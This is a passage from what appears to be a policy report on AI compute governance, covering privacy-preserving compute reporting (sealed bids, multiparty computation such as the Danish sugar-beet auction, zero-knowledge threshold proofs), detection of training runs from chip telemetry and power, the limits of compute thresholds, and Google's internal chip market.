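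Whitmer and Rashkovich (*What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, 2026) compare AB 2013 to an ingredient label and note that food, drug and car companies also resisted disclosure laws. For compute, confidential reporting in finance is a better comparison. The CFTC receives the names and positions of large futures traders every day, and those traders have as much reason to fear their rivals as compute buyers do.

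Developers' biggest deals are often public, like Anthropic's lease from SpaceX. The details most worth protecting are the dates of particular runs, the price limit and the security arrangements. An overseer doesn't need the price limit, and an inspector could check the security arrangements at the developer's office without taking a copy. The dates are harder to withhold, because a regulator that wants advance notice of a run needs to know when it will start.

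A high threshold would answer the objection about small users, since no journalist needs 69 million GPU-hours, but only if providers also stopped checking everyone's identity when they open an account. Civil-liberties groups could reply that a later government might lower the threshold. This worry is plausible, because the November 2026 rule already sets a much lower threshold for Chinese customers.

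### Sealed bids and code numbers

Some of the disagreement would disappear if a regulator could answer its questions without collecting the underlying records. Sealed bids, such as those in Computable's auction, are the simplest way to keep information from rivals. After the deadline, the auctioneer opens the bids, chooses the winners and, if the law requires it, reports the largest purchases to the regulator.

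Everyone has to trust the auctioneer, who could leak the bids or invent one to raise the price. Bidders can guard against fake bids added after the deadline by publishing digital fingerprints of their own bids before it. A fingerprint doesn't reveal the bid, but an altered bid won't match it. An auditor can later check that every bid the auctioneer counted matches a fingerprint published before the deadline. This wouldn't catch a fake bid that the auctioneer submitted before the deadline, and it doesn't prevent leaks.

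A regulator could also keep most buyers' names out of its own files by using code numbers:

1. A registrar, perhaps a public body outside the regulator, checks each company's identity and owners and gives it one code.
2. Every compute provider reports the code and the amount of compute, without the name.
3. The regulator adds up the reports for each code.
4. When a total reaches the reporting threshold, the registrar tells the regulator the name.

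This would expose a developer that split its order among ten providers, because the regulator would see ten reports of 10^25 FLOP under the same code and ask whose it was. The registrar would have to give companies with the same owner the same code, or a developer could escape notice by splitting its order among subsidiaries.

The registrar could still leak the names. It could make that harder by encrypting the list and splitting the key with a court, so that neither could open an entry alone. Code numbers also hide small buyers much better than large ones. Few companies rent 20,000 chips, so a regulator that sees that many under one code can probably guess the name. Fluence withholds names during bidding, but a system of codes shared by all providers is only an idea.

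### Publishing totals

A regulator may want to publish the total compute that companies use for training without revealing how much each one uses. But when the total covers only a few large users, the individual figures are easy to work out. Suppose three developers rented 400,000 chips between them last quarter. The one that rented 250,000 can subtract that from the total and learn that the other two rented 150,000. If one of those two has told investors that it rented 100,000, anyone who knows both figures can work out that the third rented 50,000.

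Statistical agencies withhold totals that cover too few companies or that one company dominates, to avoid revealing individual companies' figures. The CFTC publishes weekly totals of traders' positions only for markets with at least 20 large traders. Totals for frontier training might have to be withheld under similar rules. The regulator could combine them with totals for smaller training runs, or delay publication by a year so that the figures would matter less to rivals.

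Publishing only totals protects developers from one another but not from the regulator, which still holds each company's figures. Anyone who steals the regulator's files gets the figures for every company.

### The Danish sugar-beet auction

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a result from their inputs without showing each other the inputs. One way to do this is to split each number into shares that look random.

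Suppose two providers have sold compute to the same developer: 30 units from the first and 75 from the second, where a unit is 10^24 FLOP. The first provider picks a random number, 14, and adds it to 30 once, twice and three times. It sends the results, 44, 58 and 72, to three separate servers. The second provider picks 5 and sends 80, 85 and 90. Each server adds the two numbers it received:

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
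|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 30 | 44 | 58 | 72 |
| Shares of 75 | 80 | 85 | 90 |
| Sum | 124 | 143 | 162 |

The sums go up in steps of 19, so the number before 124 is 105. The developer has bought 105 units, or 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, and no server has received the 30 or the 75. A real system divides every share by a large prime number and keeps only the remainder, so a single share reveals nothing. With a further technique for comparing hidden numbers, the servers could report whether the total was above 100 without revealing the total.

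Danish farmers used this method in January 2008. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live* (Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, 2009) describes this as the method's first large-scale practical use. The farmers held contracts to grow sugar beet for Danisco, the only company in Denmark that processed it. The EU had cut its support for beet, and the industry wanted to move contracts to the farmers who could grow it most profitably. This required an auction with many buyers and sellers and a single clearing price.

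The farmers didn't want Danisco to run the auction, because their bids would reveal how profitable they were and Danisco could use that when renegotiating their contracts. Danisco wouldn't accept an auction without its involvement, partly because some farmers had pledged contracts to it as security for debts. A consultancy could have acted as a neutral auctioneer, but it would have been expensive and both sides would still have had to agree on how it protected the bids. So Danisco, the growers' association and the researchers each ran one of three servers.

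Each farmer entered a bid on a web page, stating how much they would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices. A program on the farmer's computer split the numbers into shares and encrypted them for the three servers. After the deadline, a representative of each organisation plugged in a USB stick holding the organisation's secret key and typed a password. The servers added up the hidden supply and demand at every price, then compared the totals at the middle price. If demand was higher, the clearing price had to be higher, so they discarded the lower half and tried the middle of what remained. About 12 comparisons were enough, since halving 4,000 prices 12 times leaves one.

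The auction had 1,229 bidders and transferred about 25,000 tonnes of production rights. The researchers didn't time it, but in tests with random bids on the same three laptops, the computation took less than an hour and a half, even with 3,000 bidders. In a survey of the farmers, 78% of respondents agreed that it was important to keep their bids confidential.

The system had limits that would matter more for compute. Any two of the three servers could have combined their shares and read every bid. The designers also assumed that all three organisations would follow the procedure, and they didn't protect the auction against bidders who tampered with the software. Those choices were reasonable for sugar beet, but a developer bidding $194 million would probably want stronger protection, which makes the computation slower.

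At the end, the servers revealed how much each farmer bought or sold, but not how much they would have traded at other prices. Bogetoft and colleagues had considered a simpler design in which one party removed the names and another opened the bids. They rejected it because a monopolist could learn a lot from how much farmers would trade at other prices, even without their names. A large chip owner could likewise learn a lot from anonymous bids for compute.

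The method suits a market with one clearing price, because the number of comparisons depends on the number of possible prices, not the number of bidders. It is less suited to a package auction, which has to compare combinations of bids and is already slow when the auctioneer can read them. This is a drawback because package bids reveal the most about a developer's plans.

Multiparty computation is no longer experimental. In a survey that excludes prototypes and simulations, Talviste, of the Estonian company Cybernetica, found several systems that have worked on real data. Using multiparty computation for compute reports remains a proposal.

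### Proving that a total is below the threshold

A developer might disclose even less, offering only a proof that it has stayed below 10^26 FLOP. A zero-knowledge proof can show this without revealing the total.

It starts with a commitment, a kind of sealed envelope made from numbers. To commit to an amount x, a provider picks a random number r and calculates

C = g^x × h^r

Here g and h are fixed public numbers, and the calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime. The random number r hides x, and in practice the provider can't find a different x that gives the same C. Multiplying two commitments produces a commitment to the sum of their amounts, because the exponents add.

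Suppose the threshold is 100 units of 10^24 FLOP, and a developer has bought 30 from one provider and 45 from another. The proof then has four steps:

1. Each provider signs a commitment to its amount and gives the developer the amount and the random number.
2. The regulator multiplies the two commitments. The result is a commitment to 75, though the regulator can't see that number. It divides g^100 by the result to get a commitment to the gap below the threshold, which is 25.
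3. The developer writes 25 in binary, as 0011001, and commits to each of the seven digits. It proves that each one is either 0 or 1 by answering a random challenge. If it had used any other number, it could answer correctly only by an extraordinarily lucky guess.
4. The developer proves that the seven digits add up to the hidden gap.

Seven binary digits can represent only the numbers from 0 to 127. If the developer had bought 105 units, the gap would be −5 and the developer couldn't complete the last step. The regulator learns only that the total is at most 100.

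The proof covers only the commitments the developer presents, so the developer could leave out a third provider. To prevent this, every provider could file its commitments with the regulator under the developer's code number. The regulator would then know how many providers the developer used, but not how much it bought from each.

Some cryptocurrencies already use proofs of this kind to hide the size of payments, but no compute regulator uses them. Lu thinks such technology could make reporting easier to defend in court, because providers wouldn't have to look at their customers' data.

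| Method | What the regulator learns | What stays hidden | Whom the parties must trust | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids | Whatever the auctioneer reports | Bids, from rivals | The auctioneer | In use for compute |
| Code numbers | All totals, and names above the threshold | Names below the threshold | The registrar | Proposal |
| Published totals | Every company's figures | Those figures, from the public | The regulator | In use for futures |
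| Secure multiparty computation | The clearing price and trades, or whether a total is too high | Other bids, or the separate amounts | At least two of three servers | Used for sugar beet; a proposal for compute |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That a total is within the limit | The total | The providers that sign the amounts | Used in cryptocurrencies; a proposal for compute |

### Secret figures can still be false

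None of these methods corrects a false figure. If a provider sold the use of 32,000 chips for 90 days but enters 20,000, the servers will include the wrong number in the total, and the developer can then give a mathematically valid proof that it stayed below the threshold, even if it did not.

The Danish auction didn't face this problem. A farmer who offered to buy 50 tonnes at a certain price had to buy them if that became the clearing price, so the bid needed no checking against anything else. A compute report describes something that happened in a data centre, and somebody has to check it there. Encryption can make this harder, because an official who receives only a yes or no can't notice, as a reader of ordinary reports might, that a company with a huge electricity bill claims to have sold hardly any compute.

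Both the buyer and the seller could enter the amount, and the servers could reveal only the cases where the two figures differed. This would catch mistakes and lies by one party, but not a false figure both had agreed on. Lu mentions a more ambitious idea, in which chips would measure and report their own use. The regulator would then depend on the chip's manufacturer and on nobody having tampered with the chip.

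A regulator could also pick some of the sealed figures at random, require the companies to open them, and send an inspector to check them against the data centre's logs and electricity meters. Companies wouldn't know in advance which figures the regulator would pick, so they would have a reason to report all of them honestly. But the inspector would see the real numbers for that sample, so a buyer that wants its figures believed can't keep all of them secret.

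## What allocation records can show about training and its purpose

Even if every seller reported accurate figures, an overseer would see only sold compute, and would still have to work out whether the buyer was training a model and what the model was for. Supporters of seller reporting expect officials to find most large training runs this way. Sceptics expect officials to miss many runs and to learn little about which of the runs they do find are dangerous.

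### How much frontier training passes through a sale

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, counting each chip as the number of H100s with the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Where most of them come from |
|---|---|---|
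| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google's own chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta's own chips, with some rented |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | Its own data centres in Memphis |

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. Together they account for 2.93 million of the 6.13 million H100-equivalents, so about 48% of the five developers' compute was bought from other companies. The share would be 30% if every estimate were at the end of Epoch AI's 90% range that lowers it, and 64% if every estimate were at the opposite end. The errors are unlikely to all push the share in the same direction, so roughly half is a fair guess.

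That half covers all their compute, not only training. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and serving users. In 2024, most of its R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch AI gives no such breakdown for developers that use their own chips, so the share of frontier training that involves a sale of compute could be well above or below half.

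A regulator could learn a lot from the records of a few sellers. By 2026, six companies (Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon, Google and SpaceX) were the main compute suppliers of OpenAI and Anthropic. Their records would also be better evidence than outsiders have now. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) bases its figure for Anthropic mainly on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. The memo put Anthropic's data-centre capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute that year. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year might explain the difference, and Amazon's and Google's invoices would probably settle the question.

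### Owned chips, dedicated sites and foreign providers

The largest gap is compute that companies use themselves instead of selling. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, and the company divides the rest between DeepMind and internal uses such as recommendation systems. Outsiders can't see that division, so Epoch AI's estimate for DeepMind ranges from 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

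A reporting duty on chip owners would cover more than one on sellers. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If those five companies had to report their internal use as well as their sales, officials would have records for most of the world's AI compute.

Owned and rented compute can also share a site. Willison (2026) quotes a filing in which SpaceX told investors that it was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus II, where it also rents capacity to Anthropic. An inspector who had only the site's electricity bill couldn't tell how much of the power went to each company.

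Records of long-term contracts are less informative than records of short reservations. Amazon's campus in Indiana, reportedly built for Anthropic, had the equivalent of about 470,000 H100s at the end of 2025. At the effective rate used earlier, those chips could perform 10^26 operations in about six days, or nearly 60 times a year. An order for 32,000 chips for 90 days suggests a particular training run, while a lease on the whole campus for several years shows that Anthropic could do many such runs without showing when it does one.

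Payments don't show much about how chips were used either. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum sums "regardless of usage". A bill for the minimum would be the same whether the chips ran all month or sat idle.

Anthropic is also moving away from ordinary cloud contracts. It has agreed to pay Broadcom about $161 billion in rent under five-year leases for TPUs, Google's AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* describes a strategy called Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide the building, electricity and daily operation while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. A cloud company has to track chip-hours to bill for them, but a company that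 leases out equipment mainly needs to know that the rent has arrived. Broadcom would know how many chips it delivered, and the building's operator would know how much power they drew. Perhaps only Anthropic would know how many hours the chips ran, and a law written for cloud providers might not apply to Broadcom or the operator.

Foreign providers are the remaining gap. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg calculates from Epoch AI's database that the US and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models. For an American regulator, the gap is therefore mostly China. The remote-access rule of November 2026 applies to Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad, but it can't produce records of Huawei chips in Chinese data centres. All five developers in the table belong to American companies, so the 48% figure doesn't cover China.

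### Measuring how much computation a customer did

Anyone estimating compute from an invoice has to assume how heavily the chips were used. Heim and colleagues point out that providers can often measure this instead.

In the earlier example, an invoice for 10,000 H100s over 90 days implied about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. But the provider's measurements might show that the chips sat idle for 30 days and ran at 45% of their peak for the other 60. The total would then be 10,000 × 5.184 × 10^6 seconds × 4.5 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter less.

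The best measurements come from counters inside the chips, which record how many instructions the chips execute. A provider that can't read the counters can use the flow of data through the chips' memory or the power the chips draw, though power doesn't rise exactly in proportion to the work. Traffic between machines shows which ones are working on the same job, so the provider can divide a customer's total among separate jobs. Even a measured total is an upper limit on the compute used for any one model, because some of the operations may not have contributed to it.

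| Data | Do providers collect it? | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type, number and hours | Yes, for billing | The most compute a customer could have used |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Which machines share a job, and whether it resembles training |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | Some do | How much computation the job involved |
| The customer's code and data | No, by design | What the model is for |

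### Telling training from inference

In a large training run, thousands of chips each process part of a batch of data, exchange their results, update the model and repeat. Heim and colleagues expect this to produce a recognisable pattern, with tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate, regular traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. Inference for the public is less regular because requests arrive whenever users send them.

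The researchers suggest that providers use these patterns to check what customers declare. A provider would first list the machines it offers that could train a frontier model and record how known jobs behave on them. If a customer rented such machines and declared that it would run only inference, software would compare measurements of the customer's jobs with those recordings, and staff would follow up doubtful cases. Providers told the researchers in interviews that they often collected such measurements already to improve their services.

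The evidence in 2024 was encouraging but limited. One classifier, trained on a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs at MIT, could tell ten AI model designs apart with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warned that researchers had mostly run the jobs in such studies themselves, on a few types of machine. They also thought a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to the government.

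Newer tests have done better. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine measurements that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, and read them once a second. They ran 162 different workloads on nine models of GPU. Their classifier correctly decided whether a job was training 98.2% of the time, and it mistook 3.06% of other work for training. (Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, whose draft treaty would need a test like this.)

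An error rate of 3.06% can still produce mostly false alarms. If a provider has 1,000 customers and 20 of them are training models, the classifier would flag nearly all of the 20, along with about 30 of the other 980. The provider could avoid most of these false alarms by testing only customers with thousands of chips, or by flagging a job only when the classifier assigned a high probability to training. But Rahman and Tajdari's largest machines had eight data-centre GPUs, so their result doesn't establish how well the method would work on a job that used 30,000.

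Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied whole data centres in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, but only in simulation. Training alternates between heavy calculation and lighter communication about once a second, so a site's power use rises and falls regularly. In the simulation, power readings taken at least twice a second for five minutes were enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a site running only inference would set off about three false alarms a day, and an inspector would need to combine results from many periods before accusing anyone.

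The simulation also gave 90% of the site's AI power to a single job, a setup closer to a dedicated campus than a busy public cloud. The meter detects only the rhythm, so other work with a similar cycle would also set it off. Kimpson and colleagues found that an operator could sometimes hide a training run, but in small experiments the most effective disguise required 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute to train an equally good model.

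Researchers have also begun to test declarations directly. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) includes a detector that learns from recordings of the declared work on the same chip. It checks for departures from those recordings, so it needs no examples of training. This would suit the procedure Heim and colleagues proposed, since providers can't collect examples of every kind of training in advance.

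Reinforcement learning may be the hardest kind of training to recognise. The model attempts many problems, and the developer's software adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. The chips therefore spend much of their time producing answers, as they do when serving customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference may become harder to separate as their methods converge. Rahman and Tajdari don't list reinforcement learning among the main categories of training, so their 98.2% figure may not apply to it.

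Buyers may also split their purchases to stay below a reporting threshold, but Seferis and Fist judge in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (2026) that this is probably detectable if sellers pool their records.

### One record, three possible models

Suppose three customers each rent 1,000 H100s for 30 days. One is training a language model, another a model that designs proteins, and the third a model that forecasts the weather. Each invoice lists 720,000 GPU-hours, enough for about 10^24 FLOP.

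The provider's measurements might also look alike for models with different purposes. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that innovations behind language models, such as the transformer design, have also improved models for biology, robotics and recommendations. The system that chooses posts for Instagram is a large transformer. These models mostly multiply large grids of numbers, and a chip does this the same way whether the numbers stand for words, amino acids or air pressure.

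Different kinds of model can become dangerous at different sizes. Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. A customer could reach it with 64 H100s in about 45 days, for about $162,000. Large providers presumably have many orders of that size, and they can't tell from billing records which ones involve DNA.

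Knowing the kind of model wouldn't always reveal its purpose either. Developers train general language models for many uses at once, and customers find more after release. The same model might help a company find flaws in its software and help a criminal exploit them.

A declaration would at least commit the customer to an answer, and the law could penalise false declarations. The tests described above could expose a customer that falsely claimed to be running only inference, but probably not one that falsely claimed to be training a weather model, because that is also training.

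An auditor who could read the code and data would easily tell the weather model from the protein model, but most customers wouldn't want to share either. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will let a customer prove one narrow fact, such as whether it used a certain dataset, without revealing anything else. When they wrote, nobody had fully tested this in commercial use.

A developer's own documents can fill in some of what its suppliers don't know. Anthropic's suppliers could add up their invoices to find roughly what it spent on compute in the first half of 2026 ($8.95 billion, including other infrastructure), but not how it used that compute. Gan's figure of at least 73% for everything other than paying customers comes from Anthropic's stock-market filing. Tom's Hardware subtracts an estimate for free use of Claude and concludes that training, research and internal use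 took at least 66%.

That category is still broad and covers six months of work. Tom's Hardware notes that the filing gives no rule for dividing the chips among these uses. SpaceX's filing was more specific, naming both a model in training and the site. Such statements are fairly reliable because companies can be sued for misleading investors, but a company has wide discretion over how much detail to include. To learn about a particular run, an overseer would have to ask for the developer's internal plans and job logs.

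### Does total compute still track risk?

Officials who can't learn what a model is for might still use the size of its training run as a rough guide to its danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Heim and Koessler, defends this approach with scaling laws, which are measured relationships showing that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors. Smaller errors tend to go with greater abilities, which make more serious harm possible.

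The link between errors and abilities is the less predictable one. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article that supports thresholds, gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Smaller versions could hardly do arithmetic, and the ability improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The article therefore recommends using a threshold only as a filter to decide which models deserve a closer look. Officials can apply the filter before training starts, and it spares most universities and small companies, which can't afford training runs large enough to reach the threshold.

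Critics reply that the filter increasingly lets the wrong models through. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning behind o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Yet MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that on certain maths and science tests, an ordinary model would have needed ten times as much training compute to match a reasoning model of similar scale.

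Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and another 9 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. The total, 9.9 × 10^25, is just below a threshold of 10^26, but on some tests the model might do as well as an ordinary one trained with 9 × 10^26. Epoch AI found that compute for reinforcement learning had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pre-training had been growing four- or fivefold a year. It warned that the sum of the two could become a steadily worse measure of what models can do.

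The shift towards inference creates a different problem, because a capable model may need less training compute. *Beyond Training* gives an example in which an ability that requires 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might require only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, adds that inference doesn't need a single huge data centre. The compute behind a capable system could therefore be spread over many modest orders, none of which would attract attention.

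The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer answers, so developers and users must keep paying for inference to get the benefit. If he is right, anyone who wanted to use a dangerous ability on a large scale would have to keep renting chips, and sellers would have records that could help overseers. But Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) examines Ord's argument and replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast and that the data on reinforcement learning are thin. A use that needs a conspicuous amount of compute this year may therefore soon need too little to stand out.

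*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes counting both kinds of compute, through a weighted sum of their logarithms:

score = a × log(training FLOP) + b × log(inference FLOP)

Suppose inference FLOP means the compute for one answer, a is 1 and b is 0.5. With base-10 logarithms, a model with 10^26 FLOP of training and 10^14 per answer scores 26 + 7 = 33. A model with a tenth of the training and a hundred times as much compute per answer scores 25 + 8, which is also 33. The formula captures the trade-off, but someone has to estimate the weights, and they may differ between abilities. A seller also sees only total inference, so a billion short answers could produce the same bill as a million answers each a thousand times as long.

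Researchers disagree about whether to use compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) lists Heim and Koessler among the supporters of well-designed thresholds and Hooker among the opponents, who consider them poor proxies for risk. Others would combine compute with more direct measures, such as test results for the finished model.

The shift to reinforcement learning makes sellers' records less useful, but it weakens many legal thresholds more. Estimates of training compute usually include only the final pre-training run, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out, although EU law also counts later stages. A provider bills for all the compute a developer uses, so a developer that moves half its compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning gets the same invoice as before. The shift to inference is more damaging to the records,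 because a large order is no longer a reliable sign of a newly capable model. Total compute is therefore still a sensible way to choose which customers to question first, but a small total is no longer good evidence that a customer's model is harmless.

### Evidence that would settle each part

Governments could measure within months how much frontier training a duty on sellers would cover. They could ask the largest chip owners how much compute they rented to each big customer in one quarter, how much they leased out as equipment and how much they used themselves. Developers would report how much of their compute went to training. If most frontier training used rented chips, a duty on sellers would be a good start. If the share was closer to 30%, the law would have to cover owners from the beginning.

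Classifiers need a blind trial in a working data centre with thousands of chips. The operator would keep a true log of every job while the testers saw only the measurements. The jobs should include reinforcement learning, recommendation systems and scientific simulations, since these are the most likely to cause mistakes. The trial would also have to be long, because the testers would need about 3,000 honest jobs in a row without a false alarm to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 honest jobs causes one.

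To test whether customers' declarations are reliable, auditors could read the code and data of a random sample of large customers and compare their findings with the declarations. They should also ask someone who has seen only the purchase records to guess each customer's purpose. If the declarations were nearly always true, officials could rely mostly on signed statements and occasional checks, but if many were false, better billing data would not make up for it.

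To check the argument about risk, evaluators would need results from tests of dangerous abilities and honest compute figures for the same models. Developers would have to give them separate totals for pre-training and reinforcement learning, and the compute used for each answer during the tests. With 50 or so models, evaluators could see whether the combined total predicted the results better than pre-training compute alone. They could also count the dangerous models that fell below the threshold. If the threshold missed only one, it might still be worth using alongside other checks, but it would give officials false confidence if it missed ten.

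## What efficient allocation is worth and what reporting costs it

Supporters of auctions say a market puts scarce chips to better use. Critics of reporting say buyers who must disclose their plans will bid less or go elsewhere, so chips will end up with people who make less good use of them. Both could be right, so the size of each effect matters.

Nobody seems to have measured the gain from a public compute auction. The best field evidence comes from inside Google.

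### Google's internal market

Google used to divide its training chips among business units and teams every three or six months, and the shares stayed roughly fixed until the next negotiation. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes the market that now allocates several hundred thousand of these chips. Thousands of staff use the market every day.

The managers of each business unit give their teams a regular income of credits, an internal currency that teams can spend on any type of chip in any location. Google's central managers fix each unit's total buying power by giving it a weight. If a unit has a weight of 600 and issues 1,200 credits an hour, each credit is worth 0.5 in the market's common currency. If it issued 2,400, each would be worth 0.25, so its managers can't get more chips by issuing more credits.

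Staff put their jobs in the team's queue in order of priority and can set a maximum price for each. Software then writes the bid for them, based on the queue and the team's credits. A bid is the total the team will spend on one type of chip. To keep prices steady, a team can bid only an amount it could sustain for two hours.

About once a minute, the system finds the price at which teams want exactly as many chips as are available. Each team gets the number of chips it asked for or the number its bid will buy at that price, whichever is smaller.

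| Team | Chips wanted | Bid, in credits | Chips received when 100 are available (price 1.5) | Chips received when 75 are available (price 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| 3 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 15 |

If Google takes back 25 chips to serve a surge of customers, the price rises and every team loses a quarter of its chips. Under the old system, managers would have had to decide whose chips to take.

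### Why fixed shares and chip-hours waste compute

Fixed shares work badly when teams need chips at different times. Chip-hour schemes instead let each team decide when to use its hours. One such scheme, Karma, gives priority to the teams that have used the least so far. But an hour counts the same whenever a team uses it, so the team can't show that it needs chips much more this week than next.

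Sivan and colleagues prove with small examples that a chip-hour scheme wastes compute. Suppose two teams share two chips for two weeks. Team 1 values a chip at 10 in the first week and 1 in the second, while Team 2 values it at 1 and then 10. Both ask for two chips every week, so the scheme gives each team one chip a week, worth 11 in total to each. If Team 1 had both chips in the first week and Team 2 had both in the second, each would get 20. In a market with changing prices, they would reach that result by spending their credits in the week they valued more.

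A chip-hour scheme can also give teams a reason to leave chips idle. Suppose only Team 1 wants chips in the first week, when it values them at 4 each, and both teams value them at 10 each in the second. If Team 1 uses both chips in the first week, it gains 8 but loses its priority and gets none in the second. If it waits, it gets one chip in the second week, worth 10. So it waits, and both chips sit idle for the first week.

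The market avoids this waste under certain assumptions. Sivan and colleagues prove that its result is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other division of the chips would make one team better off without making another worse off. Suppose another division made one team better off and no team worse off. That team's new chips would have to cost more than its current ones, or it would have bought them already. Every other team's new chips would cost at least as much as its current ones. The whole supply would then cost more than before, which is impossible because the chips and their prices are the same.

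The theorem assumes that no team is big enough to affect prices, and that teams can predict prices and their own needs and spend their credits as well as possible. It also assumes that teams want more chips than there are and that the chips are identical. Frontier developers break the first assumption, because a developer that wants 32,000 chips can lower the price by bidding for fewer, as in the uniform-price auction described earlier.

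The allocation also depends on who has the credits. If Google gave them all to one team that could use every chip, the result would still be Pareto efficient. So the theorem shows that no mutually beneficial swaps remain between teams, but not that the most valuable work gets done.

### The measured gain

For one popular type of chip, Sivan and colleagues compared the market's pool with a pool of similar size that still had fixed shares. On average, jobs occupied 93% of the chips in the market pool and 75% in the fixed-share pool. Low-priority jobs that had filled whatever chips were free accounted for 5.7% of the chips in the market pool and 33.5% in the fixed-share pool. Work that Google had given priority therefore occupied about 87% of the chips in the market pool and about 42% in the fixed-share pool.

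In a pool of 100,000 H100s, using 18 more of every 100 chips would be worth about $370 million a year, at the rental price used earlier of $2.35 per chip per hour.

Some of the gain may not come from the market, though, because this was a side-by-side comparison, not an experiment. The market interrupts jobs more often than fixed shares do, so teams with flexible jobs may have been more willing to use it, and such jobs can fill gaps under any system. An occupied chip may also be doing useless work. The gain from a public auction could be much smaller than 18 points, mainly because it would replace private contracts between companies that already pay for what they use, whereas Google's market replaced quarterly planning.

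The arrival of new chips is better evidence that prices changed what teams did. Google added a new type of chip to the market pool and a fixed-share pool at the same time. Use lagged well behind supply in the fixed-share pool but rose almost as fast as supply in the market pool, because teams there noticed the low price without any company-wide announcement.

The market also used chips that Google held in reserve. Some were for surges in customer traffic, and others had arrived before the business units that ordered them were due to start paying for them. Google could lend the market both kinds because it could take them back within minutes. Over ten weeks, these chips added at least about 25% to the market's capacity.

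The market's simple design counts chips regardless of how they are connected, even though a 64-chip job may need a block of connected machines. This interrupts jobs in about 1% of cases. In about 10% of cases, a team nominally has enough chips but faces competition for them in the location it needs. Sivan and colleagues acknowledge that package bids could in theory allocate resources better, but they preferred a single price that staff could easily understand. That was probably the right choice for routine jobs that can pause and resume, but we can't infer much from their results about a run that needs 32,000 connected chips for three months.

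### Why a public market might do worse

Google owns the chips and wants them used, whereas a large seller in a public market may earn more by withholding some of its supply. Google's managers can also correct a bad result by giving a team more credits, while bidders in a public auction have to supply their own money.

Google's teams also have less reason to cheat than rival companies would. Company policy forbids them to disrupt one another on purpose, but Sivan and colleagues admit that a hostile user could exploit the system. Teams pay only for jobs that run, so a team could raise the price for everyone else, at no cost to itself, by submitting a huge job that was unlikely to start. A rival company might well try this. A public market could discourage it by charging for chips as soon as it allocated them, but buyers would then sometimes pay for chips they couldn't use.

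Google's experience therefore supports spot markets and easy resale, where flexible jobs can fill gaps, more than it supports auctions that sell large blocks of compute months ahead.

Google also stores the inputs and results of every market round, including each team's demand, credits and allocation, and can replay any round exactly. A manager could find out which team wanted which chips at a given minute, how many credits it would have spent on them, and how many chips it lost when the price rose. Sivan and colleagues don't mention a field for purpose. Managers hardly need one, because they know what their teams work on and had to judge how important each team was before giving it credits.

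A regulator would need Google's project plans to interpret the same logs. But the logs cover a company's use of its own chips, which sellers' records leave out, so they would be a good place to start if the law required chip owners to report.

### What disclosure costs in an auction

Google's teams can reveal how much they value chips because no competitor reads the logs. A public buyer may worry about leaks, and that worry can change who gets the chips.

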